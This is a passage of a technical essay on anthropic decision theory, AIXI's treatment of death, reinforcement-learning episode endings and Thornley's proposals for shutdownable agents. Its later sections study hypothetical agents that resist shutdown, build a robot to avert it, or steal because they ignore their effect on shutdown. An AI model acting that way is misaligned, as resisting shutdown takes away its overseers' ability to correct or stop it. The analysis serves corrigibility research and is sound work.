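The economist Robin Hanson argued that if few simulations last through all of human history, people who might be in one should care less about the distant future and live more for today. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, expects most simulations to be short, because the computing power for one long simulation could run many short ones. But he suggests people should think of themselves as all their copies. If a person helps somebody today, every copy does the same, which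 multiplies the good done.

Suppose someone must choose between helping their neighbors, which is worth S wherever it happens, and working on the distant future, which is worth L but only in the unsimulated world. There is a 1% chance that 1,000 short-lived simulated copies of this person exist, and a 99% chance that none do. The person cares equally about everyone they or their copies might help.

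Exactly one instance is unsimulated in either case, so a policy of working on the future is worth L. Helping neighbors is worth 0.99 × S + 0.01 × 1,001 × S = 11S, so working on the future is better only if L is more than 11 times S. A CDT thirder reaches the same answer, because the thirder's credence in being unsimulated is 1/11. A CDT halfer is about 99% sure of being unsimulated and works on the future whenever L is more than about 1.01 times S. The halfer gives the copies little weight, even though they account for most of the expected good from helping neighbors.

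This supports Tomasik's claim that even a small chance of many simulations can greatly increase the relative value of helping now. It doesn't show that helping now is best, because if L is a million times S, work on the far future is still much more valuable. Tomasik himself roughly estimates that it is more valuable by several orders of magnitude. Helping may also do less good inside a simulation, since some simulations might contain a single detailed mind in an otherwise superficial world, with few real neighbors to help.

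A few agents with high stakes can therefore outweigh many with low stakes. Tomasik cites Michael Vassar's remark that someone who thinks he is Napoleon should act like Napoleon, even if everyone else who thinks so is in a mental institution, because if he is right his actions matter a lot. Suppose there is one Napoleon, who gains 1,000,000 by giving orders, and 999 patients who believe they are Napoleon. If each patient loses 10 by doing the same, the policy of giving orders gains 990,010 in total, and Vassar is right. If each loses 2,000, the policy loses 998,000 in total, so none of them, including the real Napoleon, should give orders.

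Sometimes the choice also affects how many instances of the agent exist. In *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, the forum user pallas describes a computer with two buttons. The original person gets a payoff of 1 for pressing "sim" and 0.9 for "not sim". Pressing "sim" also creates 1,000 simulated copies who face the same buttons, and each copy gets 0.2 for "sim" or 0.1 for "not sim". Nobody can tell whether they are the original, and each person cares only about their own payoff.

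A CDT agent presses "sim" because that pays 0.1 more in either role. An EDT agent, which assumes that all instances choose alike, presses "not sim". If it presses "sim", it is almost certainly a copy, and its expected payoff is (1 + 1,000 × 0.2)/1,001, or about 0.2. If it presses "not sim", it must be the original and gets 0.9.

One commenter compared this to destroying the evidence for global warming, which would make a catastrophe seem less likely without preventing it. The comparison seems apt when a copy's life is better than nothing. Pressing "not sim" lowers the original's payoff by 0.1 and benefits nobody. It looks attractive only because the EDT agent averages payoffs over whoever exists, and the average is higher without 1,000 copies who each receive a small payoff. Adding up everyone's payoffs, with absence counted as 0, gives 201 for "sim" and 0.9 for "not sim".

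The verdict depends on the value assigned to not existing, as it did with Prometheus. If each copy instead lost 5 whichever button it pressed, the total for "sim" would be −4,999. An agent choosing one policy for all instances would then choose "not sim", but a selfish original would still gain 0.1 by pressing "sim".

### Can a prediction be an instance?

A predictor might read the agent's DNA, study its past choices or find a shortcut through its source code instead of running a detailed simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction even then, because whether an agent identifies with something should arguably depend only on how that thing functions or behaves. On this view, if a prediction always matches the agent's choice, the agent has as much reason to identify with it as with a detailed simulation.

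They also give an example in which a stricter standard leads to worse results. Twins face a prisoner's dilemma wearing shoes of different colors. Each can see that she isn't the other, but their choices still match. If each gives credence only to positions with her own evidence, both defect under CDT and do worse than if they had cooperated. This is a good reason to want the wider standard if CDT has to produce the best ex ante policy. Someone who thinks defecting is right can accept the example and keep the stricter standard.

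One objection is that a prediction may not be conscious, so an agent that is aware of the boxes in front of it seems able to rule out being one. The objection is weaker if the prediction is an unconscious simulation that reproduces all of the agent's reasoning. The simulation would also conclude that it was conscious, and the predictor would record whatever it then chose.

A more serious problem is that a crude predictor's accuracy doesn't determine how likely the agent should think it is to be a simulation. The 75% accurate predictor might simulate the agent half the time, as before. Or she might always simulate it once and fill the box with probability 75% if the simulation takes one box and 25% if it takes both. Or she might run nine simulations, pick one at random, and apply the same rule to that one.

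| How the predictor reaches 75% accuracy | Thirder's credence in being simulated | Advantage of one box under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| One simulation, half the time | 1/3 | $332,667 |
| One simulation, always | 1/2 | $249,500 |
| Nine simulations, only one used | 9/10 | $49,900 |

If the predictor runs simulations, there is a fact about how many she runs, but if she only reads DNA, there is no such fact, and the agent could adopt any of these credences. Each credence leads to one-boxing, because the advantage of one-boxing is always the ex ante $499,000 divided by the expected number of instances. The credence looks more like a step in calculating the best policy than a belief about where the agent is. Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies. DiGiovanni's objection to tailoring beliefs to a decision theory is stronger here than in the Sleeping Beauty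 problem, because Beauty knows how often she might wake.

The wide standard may also be too permissive. In the formal theory, a "dependant" is any part of the world that the agent thinks depends on its policy, and the dependence may be purely evidential. If an agent regards smoking as evidence of an arterial lesion, the definition does not exclude the lesion. The agent would then give some credence to being a lesion and refrain from smoking to "cause" its own absence from the artery.

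Modeling a predictor accurately doesn't always help. A predictor with access to source code could calculate the probability of each act without simulating any individual choice. Cooper and colleagues let the agent identify with that whole calculation, and in one example the best policy was no longer ratifiable. Their method worked in that example only when they treated the predictor as if she had sampled four separate choices.

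FDT avoids these difficulties because its agent treats its decision as determining both its act and the prediction, so it doesn't need to ask whether it is the prediction. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing is therefore better by $999,000. This is twice the advantage for a CDT agent that is equally likely to be the real agent or the simulation. But FDT still lacks a general account of which predictions depend on the agent's decision.

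Tomasik takes a reasonable middle position, defining a copy as a physical structure whose high-level decision-making exactly mirrors the agent's, so that it decides whatever the agent decides. The copy must share the agent's current sensory inputs and outputs, perhaps only briefly, but it can have a different body and surroundings. A detailed simulation lasting a few seconds counts as a copy, but a genetic test does not.

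On this definition, a CDT agent's choice in the engineer's coin toss depends on how the engineer makes her prediction. If she runs the blueprint as a simulation when the coin lands tails, and tells the simulation that it landed heads, the agent pays. If she only looks for the line of code that makes such agents pay, an agent who hears "heads" can rule out tails, and refuses. An engineer who wants a CDT agent to pay therefore has a reason to use simulations and to make sure the agent knows that she does. An updateless agent pays whichever method she uses.

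## Learning agents that can die

Most of the agents considered so far knew the odds of each world in advance. A learning agent has to estimate them from experience, which it gets only while it is alive. Its actions can also kill it, so it has to weigh futures in which it no longer exists.

### AIXI and its missing probability

In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. No computer could run it, but researchers use it to prove results about how such agents would behave. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. It follows the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually giving less weight to later rewards.

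AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its environment, so it mixes the predictions of every environment that a computer program could generate:

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a)

Here h is the history so far, a is the action, e is a possible next percept, and w(ν | h) is AIXI's current credence in environment ν. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, simpler environments start out exponentially more likely. An environment whose shortest description is ten bits longer than another's has a prior 1,024 times smaller. AIXI then updates on what it sees.

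Some programs stop producing output, for example by halting after twenty percepts or getting stuck in a loop. AIXI can't exclude these programs, because no algorithm can tell in every case whether a program will keep producing output. Its hypotheses are therefore semimeasures, which *Solomonoff induction* (2026) defines by weakening a rule of probability so that the probabilities of a history's possible continuations may add up to less than the probability of the history itself.

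Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the shortfall, called the semimeasure loss:

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)

The sum runs over all possible next percepts. Suppose AIXI assigns credence 3/4 to a program that is sure to continue after action a, and 1/4 to one with a 40% chance of stopping. The loss for the mixture is then 1/4 × 0.4 = 0.1.

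Martin and colleagues interpret this number as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step. AIXI is a rule that maps a history ending in a percept to an action, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again.

### Death as a reward of zero

A more familiar way to model death is as a trap, a state that the agent can never leave and in which it receives the same percept forever. Martin and colleagues prove that, for an agent that maximizes expected reward, semimeasure loss is equivalent to a trap with a reward of zero. They add a "death percept" to the environment, give it the missing probability, and set its reward to 0. The probabilities then add up to one, and every policy keeps its value because the new terms in the sum are all zero. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also assigns the missing probability to an extra symbol.

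The agent acts as if death had a value of zero, although its designers never specified that value. If all rewards are positive, an agent that knows its environment will never take an action that leads to certain death while it has an alternative. If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action as soon as one is available.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example with two actions. Action 1 always brings a reward of 1. Action 2 brings a reward of 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the environment ends before the reward arrives. The agent multiplies the reward at step t by 2^−t, so

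Always action 1: 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

Always action 2: 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

The safe policy is better under the original rewards. Subtracting 3 from each reward makes action 1 bring −2 and action 2 bring −1. The safe policy is then worth −2 and the perilous one −1/3, so the agent prefers the perilous one. In an environment that never ended, the subtraction would have lowered both values by 3 and left the agent's preference unchanged. Here it lowers the perilous policy's value by only 1, because the agent is usually dead by the time the lower rewards would arrive.

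The choice reverses once more than 0.5 is subtracted from each reward, well before either reward turns negative. For example, with rewards of 0.25 and 1.25, the safe policy is worth 0.25 and the perilous one about 0.42. Positive rewards stop an agent from choosing certain death when it has an alternative, but they don't stop it from taking a 50% risk of death at every step.

Martin and colleagues conclude that the range of rewards sets the strength of such an agent's drive to preserve itself.

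An older definition of AIXI's value function "conditions on surviving forever", according to *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015). If an action brings a reward of 1 and then ends the environment, every history that continues past that step has probability zero, so the reward adds nothing to the action's value. The definition that Martin and colleagues use does count rewards earned before the end.

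### Why survivors grow confident

AIXI also has to learn how dangerous its environment is. Suppose an agent gives even odds to two worlds, one where it can't die and one where it has a 10% chance of dying at every step. If nothing else distinguishes the worlds, surviving n steps multiplies the odds of the dangerous one by 0.9^n.

| Steps survived | Chance of getting this far in the dangerous world | Credence in the dangerous world | Estimated chance of dying next |
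|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 12% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

Martin and colleagues prove a general version. Every risky environment has a safe counterpart in which the agent always survives and the probabilities of the other outcomes are scaled up to sum to one. Each time the agent survives a risk, its credence in the risky environment falls relative to its credence in the safe one. Only the agent's death would favor the risky environment, and the agent can't learn from that, so it grows more confident that it is safe as it survives more risks.

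They also prove that in any computable risky environment, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to zero with probability 1 as time goes on. If the risks are fixed in advance, this estimate is right in the limit whenever the agent has a positive chance of surviving forever. Such a chance requires the risks to shrink fast enough for their total to be finite, so the true risk also tends to zero. An agent that faces a constant 10% risk has no chance of surviving forever. More than half of such agents die within seven steps, and those still alive then give the dangerous world a credence of about 32%.

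The theorem covers only the actions that the agent takes, so the agent can learn that it will go on living without learning that it is immortal. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that can stay where it is, which is always safe, or jump off a cliff, which is always fatal. The agent never jumps, so nothing it sees can distinguish a world where jumping kills from one where jumping is harmless. If it starts by giving the two worlds equal probability, it will do so forever.

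Both effects appear in Wyeth and Hutter's example, with its original rewards of 1 and 2, if the agent doesn't know whether action 2 is dangerous. Let q be its credence that action 2 carries the 50% risk, and 1 − q its credence that action 2 is harmless. Always taking action 2 is worth q × 2/3 + (1 − q) × 2, which is more than 1 when q is below 3/4. An agent that starts with q at 0.7 tries action 2. If the danger is real, half of these agents die on the first attempt, and any that survive five attempts have lowered q to about 0.07. An agent that starts with q at 0.8 never tries action 2, so its q stays at 0.8 even if the action is harmless.

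### Is the confidence a mistake?

Martin and colleagues call the growing confidence counterintuitive and attribute it to an observation selection effect, since the agent only sees histories in which it has survived. But the numbers in the table are well calibrated. If 1,000 agents start in the safe world and 1,000 in the dangerous one, all of the first group and about 122 of the second are still alive after 20 steps. About 11% of the survivors are therefore in the dangerous world, which matches the credence they give to being there.

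The agent can predict which way its opinion will move if it survives, which may still seem suspicious. Before the first step, it gives the dangerous world a probability of 50%, and it knows that this will fall to 47.4% if it survives. But there is also a 5% chance that it dies, and an onlooker who saw this would be certain of the dangerous world. Averaging the two outcomes gives the original probability, 0.95 × 47.4% + 0.05 × 100% = 50%.

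Ignoring the futures in which it has died doesn't lead this agent into bad choices either. Its later choices can't affect those futures, so they cancel out when it compares its options, as does any other world it can't affect. Wyeth and Hutter likewise note that a policy that was best at the start remains best later, except after events to which the agent assigned zero probability.

Some researchers have nevertheless argued that survival tells observers little or nothing about danger. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, points out that no observers could ever discover anything except that their own species had survived so far. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, develop the idea into a warning about the geological record. Let P be the chance of a huge volcanic eruption in some period, and Q the chance that humanity survives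 one. Given that humans exist now, the probability that an eruption happened in that period is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 1/2 and Q is 1/10, this comes to 1/11, so the true chance is 5.5 times the chance inferred from the record. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no grounds for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone. They use this against the physicists Hut and Rees, who argued that particle colliders are safe because the Earth and Moon have survived 4.5 billion years of more energetic collisions with cosmic rays.

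If the anthropic shadow argument is right, AIXI's confidence is a mistake too. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, contends that the argument is wrong. He accepts the formula, which gives the frequency survivors should expect to find if they already know P. But survivors need to estimate P from the frequency they did find, and to do that they must also count their survival as evidence.

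To illustrate his point, suppose P is either 1/2 or 1/11, with even prior odds, and Q is 1/10. The record covers 11 periods and shows one eruption, which humanity survived.

| Evidence | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|
| Humanity survived all 11 periods | 281 to 1 in favor of P = 1/11 |
| Given that it survived, the record shows one eruption | 3.9 to 1 in favor of P = 1/2 |
| Both together | 72 to 1 in favor of P = 1/11 |

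The second row is the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, a low count of eruptions is evidence that the true rate is higher than the count suggests. But the first row outweighs this effect, so the overall result is the same as ignoring the shadow and comparing the two rates with the observed frequency of 1 in 11. This is because, once the number of eruptions is known, the chance that none of them was fatal depends only on Q. Thomas compares relying on the second row alone to reading a medical test without considering how common the disease is.

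He also imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where no eruption on Earth can harm her. Only Jill could have discovered that life on Earth had ended. But they have the same records, and both know that Jack exists. Jack's only extra knowledge is "I am Jack", which is equally likely at every eruption rate. If Jill may treat Earth's long survival as a sign of safety, so may Jack. *Against Anthropic Shadow* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing survival with a sky that would probably have changed color after a catastrophe. People who have the historical record learn nothing more about the risk from seeing that their sky is blue.

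The other side often compares survivors to someone who fishes with a wide-meshed net and catches only big fish. The catch is no evidence about whether the pond has small fish, because the net could not have held any. Thomas replies that this depends on where the net came from. If somebody designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the wide mesh is good evidence that the pond has no small ones. Jack's existence is like the mesh of that designed net, because it depends on how dangerous the Earth has been.

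Thomas finds the same error in work on the natural extinction rate of *Homo sapiens*. The species has lasted about 200,000 years, which favors an annual extinction risk of 1 in 100 million over one of 7 in 100,000 by about a million to one. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered whether a species might need a long time to produce anyone able to study its past. If it needed the full 200,000 years, and we take the arrival of such observers for granted, the million-to-one evidence disappears. Thomas objects that people discovered that these observers arrived, and that this should count as evidence too.

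This seems right, and it supports how AIXI updates. It also agrees with the earlier verdict on the prisoner who survives a firing squad. But Thomas admits that his analysis relies on a contested view about when people should match their credences to known chances. An agent could instead apply the Doomsday argument to the steps of its own life. If it can live for at most 100 steps, it would give the dangerous world a probability of about 31% after 20 steps, instead of 11%. The difference comes from how many steps may lie ahead, not from deaths that the agent couldn't have observed.

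The choice of update rule matters more if engineers run 100 copies of the agent in the same world, each facing its own 10% risks. Even in the dangerous world, some copy is almost sure to last 20 steps, so under minimal SSA the agent's credence that its world is dangerous stays at about 50%. Under SIA it falls to 11%, because about 12 copies survive in the dangerous world and 100 in the safe one. Someone who goes looking for a survivor to study should use minimal SSA, since they would almost surely find one in either world. Thomas makes the same point about finding ten centenarians and asking what they eat: there would have been some to find whatever the diet did. A copy that finds itself alive didn't go looking for a survivor, so 11% is the more natural answer for it.

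### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability has anything to do with death. They know of no strong argument that programs tend to stop producing output when the agent would be destroyed. Another of their papers, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but never supposes that the game is running him. An agent like this might expect a blank screen after someone smashes its hardware. Since a blank screen is a percept like any other, no probability has to be missing.

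On their alternative reading, a program that stops has merely failed to make a prediction. The semimeasure then represents a credal set, which contains every probability distribution that can be made by dividing the missing probability among the possible continuations. The agent values each policy by the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives it, then chooses the policy with the highest value.

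If rewards are never negative and can be zero, this changes nothing. The worst possible continuation is zero reward forever, which is worth the same as the end of the environment under the death reading. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two values are equal in this case. In their two-action example, however, the only rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation is a reward of 1 forever. That raises the value of the perilous policy from 2/3 to 4/3, and the agent now prefers it.

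A third option is normalization, which ignores the programs that stop and scales up the remaining predictions so that they add up to one. The agent then ignores the futures in which it does not exist and acts as if it were sure to survive.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Original rewards: safe, perilous | After subtracting 3: safe, perilous |
|---|---|---|
| Death, worth zero | 1, 2/3 | −2, −1/3 |
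| Ignorance, lowest possible reward originally 1 | 1, 4/3 | −2, −5/3 |
| Ignorance, lowest possible reward originally 0 | 1, 2/3 | −2, −7/3 |
| Normalization | 1, 2 | −2, −1 |

Shifting all the rewards reverses the agent's choice only under the death reading. Under the ignorance reading, the value of the worst continuation shifts with the others, so negative rewards no longer give the agent a reason to seek the end of its percepts. Its choice depends instead on the list of possible rewards. Adding a reward of 0 to that list makes the agent switch from the perilous policy to the safe one, even if neither action ever brings that reward.

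The ignorance reading also has a technical advantage. For suitable utility functions, a computer can approximate the worst-case value increasingly closely from below. Under the death reading, this is generally not possible if some rewards are negative.

Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst, and they suggest that a better-motivated form of normalization might exist. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a summary of the work, Wyeth adds that any use in AI safety would come much later. The reading also doesn't settle how an agent would treat its actual death. If the agent expects its destruction to look like a blank screen, what it does to avoid destruction depends on the reward it expects to receive with that screen.

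## Training episodes that end early, and agents that accept shutdown

A designer who trains a learning agent also assigns a value to the agent's absence, perhaps without noticing. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to a higher total. Trainers divide its experience into episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task, such as a game of chess or an answer to a question. An episode's return is the sum of its rewards, sometimes with later rewards discounted.

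An episode can stop by termination or truncation. In termination, the task is over because the agent has won, crashed or died, and no further reward follows. In truncation, a time limit stops a task that could have continued.

### What follows the last step

Suppose a robot in a maze gets the same reward at every step. The exit is 10 steps away and a pit is 2 steps away, and reaching either terminates the episode. If the robot reaches neither, its trainers cut the episode off after 100 steps.

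| Reward per step | Walk to the exit | Fall into the pit | Wander until time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 10 | 2 | 100 |
| −1 | −10 | −2 | −100 |

With a reward of +1 per step, the robot learns to wander. Trainers often use −1 instead to encourage speed, but the robot then learns to jump into the pit unless reaching the exit earns a bonus of more than 8. The return includes no rewards for steps after termination, so those steps count as zero, as death does for AIXI.

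Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues described this problem in 2018 for imitation learning, where a second network rewards the agent for resembling an expert. One common reward formula was always positive, which encouraged agents to stay alive, and another was always negative, which encouraged them to end the episode. The researchers added an absorbing state, which the agent enters on termination and never leaves, and had the system learn a reward for that state. If the exit and the pit both led to a state that gave the usual reward until step 100, every route in the maze would be worth the same. The robot's choice would then depend on whatever else its trainers rewarded.

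Truncation causes a different error. Suppose a task pays +1 per step forever and the agent discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9, so the future is always worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the episode stops at a time limit and the learner counts all later rewards as zero, it values the last step at 1, even though that step looks the same as earlier steps worth 10. Fabio Pardo and colleagues, also in 2018, proposed that when a time limit exists only for convenience in training, the learner should use its own estimate of the later rewards, giving 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. When the deadline is part of the task, the agent should be able to see how much time it has left. Gymnasium, a standard toolkit for such experiments, now has separate signals for termination and truncation.

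According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all software for training language models leaves later rewards undiscounted, and many set-ups give a single reward when the answer is complete. A correct answer then gets the same return whatever its length, whereas discounting would favor short answers. *ProCredit* (2026) calls this effect a "length tax" and puts it at 5% per extra turn with a discount factor of 0.95, so a success 20 turns later is worth about 36% as much. In its experiments, discounting shortened the agents' runs on both easy and hard tasks.

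Rewarding length has the opposite effect. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026), researchers added a reward that grew with the length of a model's reasoning. The model learned to write repetitive nonsense until it hit the maximum length, and its accuracy collapsed. The researchers then proposed giving the bonus only when the final answer was correct. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes how other trainers cut the reward of any answer that runs past a limit, which in effect treats running out of time as failing the task. These results all concern how long a model continues with one answer or task, so they are weak evidence about how it would respond to being switched off.

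### Which decision theory does training produce?

Trainers score a policy over all its episodes, including the ones that ended early, which resembles judging the policy ex ante. But many training methods also assign credit to individual choices, which can lead to different behavior.

Suppose trainers put an agent through Parfit's hitchhiker thousands of times. The driver reads the agent's policy and offers a lift with probability p, the policy's own chance of paying once in the city. If she drives off alone, the episode ends with a loss of 1,000,000. The average return is

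−1,000p² − 1,000,000(1 − p)

An agent that always pays averages −1,000, and one that never pays averages −1,000,000. Trainers who compare whole policies by their returns will keep the one that always pays. A value-based learner instead estimates how much reward follows each act in each state. In the city, paying costs 1,000 and refusing costs nothing, so it learns to refuse. Episodes that ended in the desert never reached the city, so they don't affect its estimates there.

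*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) argues that an agent that learns to maximize the usual kind of value function will behave as if it updates, because that function counts only present and future rewards. The paper adds that, to behave in a more updateless way, the agent would have to maximize something that included past rewards too.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, proved a related result for problems in which outcomes depend directly on the agent's policy. They considered value-based learners that keep trying every act but increasingly choose the one that seems best. If such a learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that no act would do better given that the agent follows the policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, one box holds 5, and the predictor puts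 10 in the opaque box with a probability equal to the policy's chance of one-boxing, otherwise leaving it empty. Always taking only the opaque box earns 10, while always taking both earns 5. But for any given policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more on average than taking only the opaque one, so the learner can settle only on two-boxing.

The same learner will take one box if the predictor forecasts each act separately. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary learning problem if the predictor has a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomize unpredictably. At 90% accuracy, one-boxing yields 9 on average and two-boxing yields 6, and the learner discovers this by trying both. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports an earlier trial in which basic learners also chose the option with the highest expected utility in Newcomb's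 problem and the prisoner's dilemma. The algorithm therefore looks like CDT in one environment and EDT in the other, although nobody programmed it with either theory.

A learner that stops exploring other acts can stay with any policy that always chooses the same act, including one-boxing, because it never discovers that two boxes would have brought more. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death reads a traveler's policy and goes to the city where he expects to find them. The traveler's best policy is to choose between two cities at random with equal probability, but a learner that nearly always takes whichever act currently looks better can never settle on that policy.

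Bell and colleagues think such dependence on policy is common in practice. A self-driving car might learn from random trials that careful driving is best. But other drivers may start cutting off cars of this type once they know the cars are always careful. The trials would then have overstated the benefit of always driving carefully.

Changing which choices the trainers reinforce can reverse the result in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor forecasts by running the policy once, and the trainers reinforce that sampled choice as well as the real one. One-boxing gains 10 when it is the forecast and loses 5 when it is the real choice, a net gain of 5, so the agent learns to take one box. A CDT agent that thinks it may be the simulation reasons in much the same way. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* cites Bell and colleagues'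 result as a reason to evaluate policies directly.

The person who assigns the rewards may have a decision theory too. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that try to maximize a score from an overseer, where the overseer scores each act by its expected utility. The agent's behavior then depends on both its own decision theory and the one the overseer uses to calculate the score. For example, an overseer who evaluates the hitchhiker's payment given that the hitchhiker is already in the city would score it as a loss of $1,000, and an agent seeking a high score would refuse to pay.

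The results about value-based learners don't show how a language model will decide once it can reason about its own situation. Even if its trainers selected it for doing well across all episodes, it may notice that it is running, rule out the episodes that ended before this point, and choose as an updating agent would.

### Preferences between runs of the same length

Suppose an agent will shut down after either a short run, worth 5, or a long run, worth 10, each with probability 0.5. It can resist shutdown, which lowers the value of either run by 1 but raises the probability of the long run to 0.9.

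| | Chance of the long run | Value if short | Value if long | Expected utility | Value with weights fixed at one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.9 | 4 | 9 | 8.5 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximizes expected utility resists shutdown, because resisting raises its expected utility from 7.5 to 8.5. An agent whose weights for the two lengths don't depend on what it does loses 1 by resisting, whatever those weights are.

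Elliott Thornley has proposed training agents to choose in this second way. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) calls the central condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent has preferences among trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad they are. Thornley intends this as a fallback in case trainers fail to make the agent want what people want or to make it dislike resisting shutdown.

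A more obvious remedy is to give the agent a bonus for a short run, which amounts to choosing a value for its absence. In the example, the agent would still resist if the bonus were less than 2.5. If it could also give up 1 to make the short run more likely by 0.4, it would do so for a bonus of more than 7.5. The range of safe bonuses shrinks as the agent has to give up less to influence shutdown. If it has to give up only 0.01, the bonus must fall between 4.975 and 5.025, and the designer must recalculate it whenever the value of the long run changes. Thornley cites two theorems which suggest that, under some innocuous-seeming assumptions, agents will rarely lack a preference about when they shut down. Both theorems assume that preferences are complete, which roughly means that any lack of preference between two options disappears as soon as one gets slightly better.

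Incomplete preferences are familiar from everyday life. Someone may prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, yet have no preference between either of them and pistachio. Thornley defines preference by behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

This seems to imply that a POST agent will choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that, outside training, the agent always chooses between gambles that cover the same possible lengths of life, rather than directly between a short life and a long one, and it can have preferences between those gambles. The gambles cover the same lengths because a competent agent gives some probability to every possible length whatever it does. If it ruled one out, no evidence could change its mind.

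In another ice cream example, a shop gives away a flavor chosen by spinning a wheel, and the seller offers to bias the wheel for a dollar. A customer who has no preference between the flavors won't pay. Similarly, an agent that has no preference between lengths won't give anything up to make one length more likely than another. Thornley calls this condition Neutrality and proves that a neutral agent never resists shutdown when some way of allowing it is at least as good as resisting at every length and better at one. He thinks such an option almost always exists, since resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used to pursue its goals.

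Neutrality doesn't settle choices in which each option is better at a different length. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now, or invest and earn $3 later if it is still running. The first option is better if the run is short and the second if it is long. Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, on which the agent chooses X over Y whenever

Σ u(X | length l) > Σ u(Y | length l)

The sum covers all the possible lengths without weighting them by probability. Investing scores 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests. In the shutdown example, allowing scores 15 and resisting scores 13. Trainers can make some lengths count more than others by changing the scale of utility at each one. If a dollar counts half as much in short runs, the agent behaves as if short runs were half as likely.

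In the general formula for absent worlds, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ treats p(a), the chance that it is present, as constant. A CDT agent does the same when considering its own creation, but the neutral agent does so even for a shutdown it could prevent. It can have accurate beliefs about its influence over the shutdown, but it gives that influence no weight.

### How a neutral agent can still go wrong

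An agent that ignores its effect on the chance of shutdown can be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent earns its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and earns another $100 if it is still running afterwards. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works and a 1% chance if it steals, so the user's expected gain is $100 from working and $3 from stealing. But the neutral agent steals, because stealing earns $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down.

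Thornley replies that the agent will at least let its operators shut it down, and they can then retrain it to care about the law. If they reduce the value of stealing from 2 to 0, working is better at both lengths. This is an advantage over an agent that resists correction, but it doesn't help if the first reckless act is a disaster.

Neutrality can also fail to prevent resistance when an agent could learn about its own abilities by surviving. Suppose the agent cares only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 in a short run and 3 in a long one. If it resists, it makes none in a short run, but surviving would show that it is powerful enough to make 10 in a long one. Neutrality doesn't settle the choice, and Neutrality+ with equal weights favors resisting by a total of 10 to 4. Thornley expects such an agent to resist only feebly, because surviving with almost no effort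 would be even better evidence of power. In his version, a token effort yields 11 paperclips in a long run and raises the chance of that run only from 10% to 10.01%. This reply depends on the agent's evidence having this particular pattern.

Averaging only over the runs that last creates a further problem. Suppose a coin toss will determine what a money-making agent can earn. If the coin lands heads, the agent earns nothing more and has a long run. If it lands tails, the agent will probably shut down early, but it earns an extra $3 if it doesn't. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will prevent the early shutdown in most of the tails cases.

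| | Chance of a long run with no extra money | Chance of a short run | Chance of a long run with $3 extra | Average earnings in long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | $2.50 |
| Robot | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | $3.33 |

Every run also includes $2 from earlier steps, so short runs are worth $2 with or without the robot. The neutral agent builds the robot because it adds lucrative runs to the long group, which raises that group's average. This also makes long runs more common, although the agent doesn't care about that. Thornley responds that this works only if the agent can commit itself or its robot before the coin lands. Once the agent has seen the result, resisting would lower its payoff at each length, so it allows shutdown.

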